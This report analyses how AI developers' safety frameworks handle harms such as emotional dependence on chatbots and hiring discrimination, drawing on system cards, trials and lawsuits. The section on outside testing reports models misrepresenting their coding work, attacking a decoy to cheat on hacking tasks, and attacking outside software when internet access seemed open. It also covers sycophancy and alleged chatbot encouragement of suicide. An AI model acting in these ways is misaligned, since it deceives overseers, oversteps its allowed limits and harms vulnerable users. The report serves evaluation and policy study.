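In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said that the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for problems such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track its progress than to block a launch. It promised that its safety review would from then on formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if users in trials liked the model.

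OpenAI has kept its promise on testing, at least for a while and for some behaviours. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, against 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. On the mental health test, which covers conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926, where 1 would mean that no answer broke the rules. The August score is low partly because OpenAI deliberately made the test hard. Even so, the public had been using the August model for weeks before OpenAI had this test.

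The Astra card shows further progress on honesty. In coding tasks that OpenAI had selected to provoke false reports, Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also now requires alignment tests before Astra-based models can be used inside the company. This requirement is the clearest sign that a behaviour problem can now keep a model from being used, but OpenAI introduced it in response to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking abilities.

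OpenAI's Astra card reports no score for flattery and does not describe any decision to approve the model's personality. OpenAI may well have made one, since its 2025 promise concerned internal review, not what it would publish. On the public evidence, OpenAI has extended its testing, but outsiders cannot confirm that a flattering model would now fail.

### How much force the two kinds of policy have

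The Astra card allows a direct comparison, because OpenAI handled both kinds of harm in the same release.

| Question | Tracked harms | Harms outside the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold? | Yes. The framework defines High and Critical in words, and OpenAI sets indicative scores for many of its biology tests | None stated for mental health, emotional reliance or the protection of teenagers |
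| Can a bad result block release? | Yes, until OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient | OpenAI promised this for behaviour problems in 2025, but gives no blocking score for wellbeing |
| Who decides? | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and OpenAI's leadership decides | The card does not specify |
| Does OpenAI publish the result? | Yes, with a public summary of an internal report on safeguards | For wellbeing, yes; for bias, employment and energy, no |
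| Does an outsider check it? | Yes, including SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cybersecurity | The card names no outside tester |

The missing threshold matters most, since the other differences largely follow from it. OpenAI set its line for one virology test at 31%, roughly the score that only the top fifth of 36 virology experts reached. Astra scored 55.78%, so anyone can see that it crossed the line. For wellbeing, OpenAI mentions a "safety bar" but gives no figure for it, and instead compares each model with an earlier one. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that followed Astra in September, did about as well as their predecessors on the mental health tests, and OpenAI released them. That may have been reasonable, but a comparison with the previous model cannot show whether that model was good enough, and it can hide a slow decline over successive releases.

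Wellbeing would be harder to reduce to a single score than virology, where most questions have a right answer. Still, OpenAI could use a wellbeing score as one piece of evidence among several, as it does with its biology scores.

Other developers also leave gaps in what they publish. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found in its 2026 edition that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks (tests of qualities such as fairness, safety and truthfulness) remains patchy. The 2024 edition reported that leading developers chose different responsible-AI benchmarks, which makes their models hard to compare. Counting benchmark results misses tests that developers design themselves, such as OpenAI's simulated conversations, so it probably understates how much testing they do. But private tests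 do little to help a customer find out which of two models is less biased.

Outside testers can find things that a developer's own tests miss. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to solve extremely difficult hacking problems while a decoy system nearby offered a way to cheat. Astra never attacked the decoy, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a different simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in reality, but OpenAI's test alone would have been more reassuring. The card's account of the wellbeing tests mentions no outside body.

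The protections for tracked harms also have weaknesses. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmaps public goals and "not hard commitments", and it declines to promise to follow its recommendations for the whole industry if competitors do not. Developers can also move their thresholds. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new wording requires a model to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, which makes the change a weakening of the policy in his view, and he criticises Anthropic for calling it a clarification in the system card.

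Critics could make that argument because Anthropic had published both versions of the threshold and recorded the revision. A developer that has never written down how much flattery or bias is too much can lower its standard without revising any document.

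## Does emotional dependence on chatbots meet the tests?

Developers have done more to measure emotional dependence than any of the other three harms missing from the frameworks. OpenAI tests its models for it, Anthropic has looked for it in real conversations, and researchers have run several large trials with human participants.

Emotional dependence differs from ordinary attachment because it harms the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone may talk to a chatbot every evening and miss it during an outage without being any worse off. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey of chatbot users in which attachment correlated with higher wellbeing, but also with a less clear sense of self.

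Dependence also differs from trusting a chatbot's answers too much, since a person who follows bad medical advice from ChatGPT may have no feelings about ChatGPT. Dependence is also different from a chatbot's failure to respond well in a crisis, which can happen in someone's first conversation. But it may make such failures more likely, because dependent people talk to the chatbot for longer, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards can fall short in long conversations.

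### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or anything they chose. They measured dependence, including distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

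People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable. The regression coefficients for daily use were 0.10 for dependence, 0.03 for loneliness (on a four-point scale) and −0.05 for socialising (on a scale from 0 to 5). Few participants seem to have been seriously dependent, since the average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45.

The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions they registered in advance, which concerned the chatbot's voice and the subject of conversation. The results on those questions were less alarming. At equal levels of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal subjects were also less dependent than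 those with a free choice, though slightly lonelier. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off overall.

A later paper on the same trial, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is more worrying. It compared participants' answers before and after the trial on whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal subjects, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. It hardly changed among those assigned non-personal subjects. The personal group moved furthest from human support, yet scored lower on dependence than the free-choice group. A scale that focuses on distress and need can miss people who stop confiding in their friends, although a stated preference may not match what people do.

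In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of a model's design. They altered the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model, to make five versions of differing warmth. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

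The warm versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the cold ones, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by almost as much. Meanwhile, the warm versions became less enjoyable, with people rating them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

Addiction researchers distinguish between wanting something and liking it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and called this a signal of dependency forming. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the comparison combined warmth with emotional subjects, one more person showed it for every 11.

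However, the warm versions made no measurable difference on established scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing. People assigned emotional subjects ended the month in worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model's design can cause attachment, but much weaker evidence that it causes harm, at least within a month and among the general population.

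Two smaller trials had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes the other, in which researchers assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with in-person contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot. Sycophancy may therefore do more harm than companionship itself, which would make the GPT-4o episode more serious than its short duration suggests.

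### Benefits to lonely users

Chatbots may also help some of the people who seem most at risk. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions reported higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey of older people in Guangzhou, China, in which those who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. But among those users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it cannot establish whether the dependence or the loneliness came first.

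The evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that these can reduce symptoms in the short term. There is less evidence that general companionship from chatbots helps, and some evidence against it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing because users had less contact with people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues in which users valued the emotional validation and the chance to rehearse social situations, but their social media posts showed more signs of distress.

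These benefits are a good reason not to ban companionship, but only a weak one for failing to track dependence. A developer could try to keep whatever helps lonely people while discouraging the exclusive attachment that seems to harm them. In the British trial, people found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, so a developer could probably make a model encourage attachment less without making it less useful.

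### Dependence in real conversations

Trials in which volunteers chat for a few minutes a day are unlikely to capture the worst cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had another copy of Claude rate each conversation from "none" to "severe" on several scales. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

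Anthropic reports severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, such as when a user no longer knew who they were without Claude. Severe reliance, in which people seemed unable to get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. The share of people affected could be quite different. OpenAI, for example, estimates that signs of heightened attachment appeared in 0.03% of ChatGPT messages but among 0.15% of weekly users.

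Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, make judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Usually they could identify only the potential for it, but in 0.018% of conversations they found signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. They do not treat attachment as a harm in itself, but potential disempowerment was more likely to become actual when the user was strongly attached.

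Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, but not when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A developer that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse without noticing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

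### How many people might chatbots harm?

OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dataconomy (2025) applied the first figure to ChatGPT's user base of more than 800 million a week. Taking 800 million:

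800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

Suppose that ChatGPT gravely harmed 1 in 1,200 of them. This rate is invented and unrelated to Anthropic's figure for attachment.

1,200,000 ÷ 1,200 = 1,000 people

That would fall just short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, while a rate of 1 in 400 would mean 3,000 people, enough to meet the definition. None of the trials could have detected either rate. If the 2,028 people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial resembled ChatGPT's users, only about three of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

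The 1.2 million figure is an estimate of how many people show signs of danger, and it does not show what caused the danger. Many people would be planning suicide even if chatbots did not exist, and some of them will inevitably be among ChatGPT's 800 million users. ChatGPT may have made some of these people worse, helped others stay alive, and made no difference to the rest. The figure also counts suicidal users, who may or may not be dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI says its categories overlap but does not say by how much.

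Even the count is uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 users who had no suicidal plans, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million.

To estimate how many people ChatGPT has harmed, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar people without it, or with a different version. They could ask a random group to stop using chatbots, but *Optimising for Flourishing* found little research comparing use with abstention. Suicide is also too rare for a trial of a few thousand people to measure, and it would be unethical to assign people in crisis to a model that might harm them.

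Developers are in a better position to find out. OpenAI could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users first, then compare how often people in each half showed signs of a crisis. Researchers could also study outages, which interrupt use for reasons unrelated to anyone's state of mind. Counting deaths or hospital admissions would be harder, because someone would have to link chatbot accounts to medical records without violating users' privacy.

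### The lawsuits

Courts are considering the same question of causation in individual cases. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, displaced his family and friends, and encouraged him to take his own life (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). By March 2025, they say, he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

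Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and blames his "misuse" of the product. The company says that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, and that he had turned to people he trusted, who ignored him. The Raines allege both dependence and a failure to respond to a crisis, so a court could hold OpenAI liable for that failure without deciding much about dependence.

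In February 2026 the San Francisco court brought twelve such cases together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. One unsettled issue is whether ChatGPT is a product, since the law on defective products doesn't traditionally apply to services. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

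An earlier case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, might have provided some guidance. A federal court in Florida allowed defective design claims against the maker of a companion chatbot to proceed, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains.

State governments also took OpenAI to court in 2026. Florida sued in June and eight more states on 14 October (CNA, *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*). They accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and of designing it to win users' trust by being agreeable. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations.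 Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). In reply to the eight states, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*).

Not all the lawsuits concern dependence. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced dark ideas about life and death over three months of philosophical discussion, and alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). He died six months after OpenAI announced its improved safeguards. If true, the allegations suggest that a model can contribute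 to a death without the long dependence the Raines describe.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) pointed out that the states' allegations had not been proven in court when they sued. In late 2026, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. A verdict for the Raines would establish what happened to one teenager, but not how many others ChatGPT had harmed.

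### Applying the five tests

OpenAI's first test requires a plausible causal pathway, and dependence probably passes. A warm model makes people more attached, and personal conversations with ChatGPT shift their preference from human support towards AI. Someone who has withdrawn from other people may then have only a chatbot to turn to in a crisis, when a bad answer could be fatal. The trials support the first two steps, but the evidence for the last is mainly individual cases and unproven allegations. Even so, this pathway is at least as well documented as the one OpenAI accepts from AI self-improvement to severe harm.

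Whether emotional dependence can be measured depends on what OpenAI chooses to measure. In October 2025 the company introduced a test for emotional reliance and made the subject part of its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 out of 1 and the October version 0.976. Clinicians who judged the new model's answers found 42% fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental health subjects, so even experts don't fully share a standard for a good answer.

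These tests measure how a model responds to someone who already shows signs of dependence. They do not measure whether the model makes people dependent, and a high score does not prove that users are better off. OpenAI's criterion concerns capabilities, but dependence has more to do with how a model tends to behave than with what it can do.

Experiments with people could fill part of the gap, as Google DeepMind's do for manipulation. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm models produced the most attachment, and that the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from Llama's default behaviour to that level of warmth. A developer could run a similar trial before release and set a limit on how much attachment a model may cause. Nobody yet knows how much attachment would predict thousands of grave injuries, so dependence passes this test only in part.

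Severity is the most disputed test. The lawsuits involve far fewer than thousands of deaths, although families can only sue if they discover what their relative discussed with a chatbot. OpenAI's definition sets no period over which to count victims and does not specify whether a severe psychiatric illness is a "grave injury". If the definition is read broadly, a low rate of harm among ChatGPT's users would meet it, as the calculation above illustrates. Until someone estimates that rate, OpenAI could reasonably decide either way.

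Studies published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, described users of the companion app Replika who felt understood by it and formed deepening bonds with it. The scale of emotional attachment to chatbots may be net new, however. In Kirk and colleagues' initial survey, a third of British participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and far more of them had used general-purpose assistants than companion apps. Dependence therefore seems to pass the net-new test, even though companion apps could cause it on a smaller scale before frontier models existed.

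Dependence is most likely to fail the last test, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. It usually develops over weeks or months, which gives friends time to notice, the user time to seek help and possibly recover, and the developer time to change the model. A suicide is irreversible, as is any death, but the test is whether anyone can still prevent the harm.

Recovery may be harder than this suggests, because a developer that withdraws a harmful chatbot can distress the people who depend on it most. This is a reason to act early, but it does not make dependence irremediable in the way a spreading pathogen is.

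OpenAI can therefore leave dependence off its main list without contradicting its own criteria. As with persuasion, it has less reason to leave dependence off its list of research categories. Such research could produce the missing estimate of how often chatbots cause grave harm.

### The proposal for "affective safety"

Some researchers think the problem lies with the tests themselves. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) propose a separate field for the risks AI poses because people have emotions. It would cover damage to human relationships, systems that misread the emotions of particular social groups, and what they call self-alienation, where a person's feelings gradually reflect a system's influence more than their own history and values. They argue that existing safety frameworks cover these harms narrowly or not at all, and that testing single answers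 misses harm that builds up over months of messages that may each be harmless.

OpenAI's simulated long conversations partly answer this criticism, but they can't show whether a real user loses friends. The larger problem is the proposal's breadth. Ifländer and colleagues count as a harm any effect on a person's emotional life that sets back their psychological wellbeing, whether or not that person recognises it. That definition would cover a teenager who stops seeing friends, but also an adult who is upset for an afternoon by a chatbot's blunt answer. It may be useful for deciding what to study, but before a developer could use it to block a release, someone would have to specify how much damage is too much and over how many months to measure it.

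## Does discrimination meet the tests?

Researchers can measure discrimination much more precisely than emotional dependence, and did so long before language models existed. But employers were also turning people down because of their race or sex before then, so it is not obvious that frontier AI adds anything new. This makes it harder to argue that developers should track discrimination.

AI can discriminate in several ways. A model may help an employer, a bank or a hospital make decisions that treat similar people differently. It may portray a group in demeaning ways, for example by casting immigrants as the criminals in its stories. Or it may serve some people worse than others, for instance by giving poorer answers to questions written in a dialect. Unequal decisions are the most likely to meet OpenAI's tests because they can cost someone a job, a loan or medical treatment. The evidence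 on such decisions comes mainly from hiring.

### Experiments with identical résumés

Researchers test for hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of equally good applications with different names. In one such experiment, published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black names.

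For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and say "yes" or "no" to giving each candidate a phone interview.

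The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from May 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White candidate, and in 443 only the Black candidate:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

GPT-3.5 favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the human employers did. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

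The results for sex changed in the same way. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that the further training developers use to make models behave well after their initial training first overcorrected the bias and then brought it closer to zero. But they did not compare any model before and after that further training, so they cannot confirm this.

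In 2023, however, Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or sex in a few models. They used real résumés that also differed in other ways, so the effect of a name is hard to isolate. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested dialect instead of names. The models they studied matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when they described Black people favourably in answer to direct questions. A model that shows no bias in a test of names may therefore still be prejudiced.

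The experiment by Gao and colleagues also has practical limits. The models gave one-word answers, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Many of the models were small, cheap versions rather than the flagship models for which developers write their frameworks. An employer might give a model quite different instructions.

### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), has a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap between groups is large enough to matter. It divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If the result is below four-fifths, or 0.8, the agency generally regards it as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. Suppose a screening tool accepts 50% of men and 38% of women:

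38 ÷ 50 = 0.76

This is below 0.8, so the tool may have an adverse impact on women. It does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the gap may be due to chance if few people applied, and the employer may be able to show that the tool selects people who are better at the job. A ratio above 0.8 can also count as adverse impact if the gap is significant both statistically and in practice.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 2.12 points, like GPT-3.5's, would give a ratio of 0.96 if the employer accepted half of its White applicants, but a failing ratio of 0.79 if it accepted only a tenth of them. So although a developer can measure a model's bias before release, it can't tell whether a particular employer will break the rule.

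*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to real decisions, using data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The data covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recommend people who played like current staff in the same role, and some positions shared a model. Among applicants who stated their race, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which comfortably passes the rule.

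However, US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When the researchers did so, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The games did not openly involve race, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. The researchers think they may have underestimated the problem, because most applicants did not state their race and the analysis left out positions with too little data.

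### What does a model add to human discrimination?

Prejudiced recruiters already existed in 2021, the baseline for OpenAI's net-new test. The main argument that AI adds something new is "algorithmic monoculture", where many employers rely on the same algorithm and so may all reject the same people.

Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they showed that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use their own, less accurate method. A shared algorithm can repeat the same mistake at every firm, while separate methods make different ones.

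An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if every other employer uses the same algorithm. Creel and Hellman consider this "systemic exclusion" unfair even when the algorithm is accurate overall, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). Bommasani and colleagues extended the argument in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), predicting that outcomes would become more uniform even if systems shared only some components. This matters for frontier developers because many hiring tools could be built on the same few models.

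The pymetrics data offer some support. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of the applicants for a position. If the decisions had been independent, the share of people rejected from all of four positions would have been roughly:

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 3%

The actual share was 10%. This calculation is rough because some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

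The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so nobody was unacceptable to all employers. But people apply to only a few jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

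The shared vendor may not have caused all of this. Independent human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weaker applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by different employers were close to independent. But that experiment used fictitious résumés designed to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for recruiters to agree. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications.

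Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A person whom the first employer ranks second may well be the next employer's first choice. Monoculture could change who is left out, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect it to exclude a racial group more often. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one guarantees that a whole group is excluded. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm could not exclude a whole group, but separate algorithms still could, through an unlucky combination of rankings.

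This is a strong reply to the claim that monoculture leaves more people unemployed, but it is weaker if the same people are rejected every time. In a single round of hiring, ten people miss out under either system. Over several years, a fixed shared ranking could keep leaving out the same ten, while separate rankings would be more likely to leave out different people each time. Long unemployment can damage a person's finances and health. Still, this harm could fall on anyone the algorithm ranks low, whatever their race or sex, so it isn't necessarily discrimination.

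Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct. Correction seems possible, since some recent models in the experiment by Gao and colleagues showed smaller gaps by race than human employers did. An employer who replaced a prejudiced recruiter with such a model might treat applicants more fairly. But accuracy alone does not ensure fairness. Research on lending by Fuster and others, which Gao and colleagues cite, found that machine learning could predict more accurately while widening differences between racial groups.

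The pymetrics data are the best evidence that the harm from monoculture is real, but they are also evidence that it did not require frontier AI. They run from December 2018 to December 2022, so employers were already sharing a vendor's algorithms before OpenAI's baseline.

Discrimination might still pass the net-new test because of frontier models' scale or low cost. A small firm that could never have commissioned a model from pymetrics can now paste applications into a chatbot, and the same model may also assess loans or insurance claims. Using models from different developers might not prevent a shared bias, since the models that favoured Black candidates in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from eight developers. But nobody has shown that frontier models have made hiring more uniform than the older tools did, and the evidence that discrimination passes the test is so far weaker than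 the evidence for biological weapons.

### The other four tests

Discrimination is plausible in the ordinary sense, because a biased model can lead an employer to reject someone unfairly. But OpenAI requires a pathway to severe harm, and the steps from many unfair rejections to such harm are harder to identify.

Discrimination does better on measurability. A developer could run thousands of paired résumés through a model before release and set a limit on the gap in how it treats them. As with emotional dependence, this would measure how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do, and the result would depend on the instructions the model was given. But the test is much easier to repeat than a month-long trial with human participants.

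Severity is the biggest obstacle. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that pymetrics would have recommended 40,833 more applications from Black and Asian people if it had treated them like the most successful group in the positions with adverse impact. Suppose each missed recommendation cost the applicant $10,000, an invented figure that is probably too high, since a recommendation is not a job:

40,833 × $10,000 ≈ $408 million

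That is far below hundreds of billions of dollars, though it covers only one vendor over four years. A more basic problem is that an employer that unfairly rejects one person usually hires another. The first person's loss is largely the second person's gain, so the damage to the economy as a whole may be small even when the injustice is large. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not include unfairness. Discrimination in medical care could more easily meet the definition, since patients can die if a model wrongly gives them low priority, but it would have to happen on a very large scale.

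Discrimination probably also fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. Each rejection takes effect at once, but any severe cumulative harm would build up over years, giving developers time to correct their models. An applicant who wins in court may receive compensation. NVIDIA's framework does name discrimination, which shows that a developer can cover it without adopting OpenAI's criteria.

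### Can anti-discrimination law do the job instead?

One argument for leaving discrimination out of safety frameworks is that the law already forbids it. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work based on race, sex and some other characteristics. It covers both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking procedure disadvantages a group and the employer can't show that the job requires it. Disparate impact is the more useful idea for AI, because an employer may use a biased model without intending to discriminate.

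Mobley v. Workday, a case in California, is the most important test of how the law applies to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying he had been rejected for 80 to 100 job applications made through its system. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but ruled that Workday could be treated as an employer for the purposes of the case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday denies the allegations and says its customers control their own hiring.

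In June 2026, Lin allowed most of the claims to continue, including claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, stresses that Lin did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. On 10 November, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined an age discrimination claim. Workday argues that the disputed features came from two different companies, used different training data and could be configured by each customer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If that is right, the applicants may not have faced the same algorithm, which would also weaken the claim of monoculture. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that the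 hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Even if the applicants won, frontier developers would not necessarily be liable. Workday sells hiring software, and the applicants allege that its own systems scored and rejected them. OpenAI or Anthropic might only supply a general model to a company like Workday, which would then write the instructions and sell the result to employers. The developer could argue that others decided how to use the model, and OpenAI could add that its usage policy forbids automated employment decisions without human review. A ruling against Workday would give future applicants a precedent for suing suppliers, but they would still have to persuade a court to extend it to the developer of the underlying model.

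Meanwhile, the federal government has been withdrawing from this area of law. In May 2023 the EEOC published *Title VII and AI*, guidance on how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools. Two years later, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that could contain biases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

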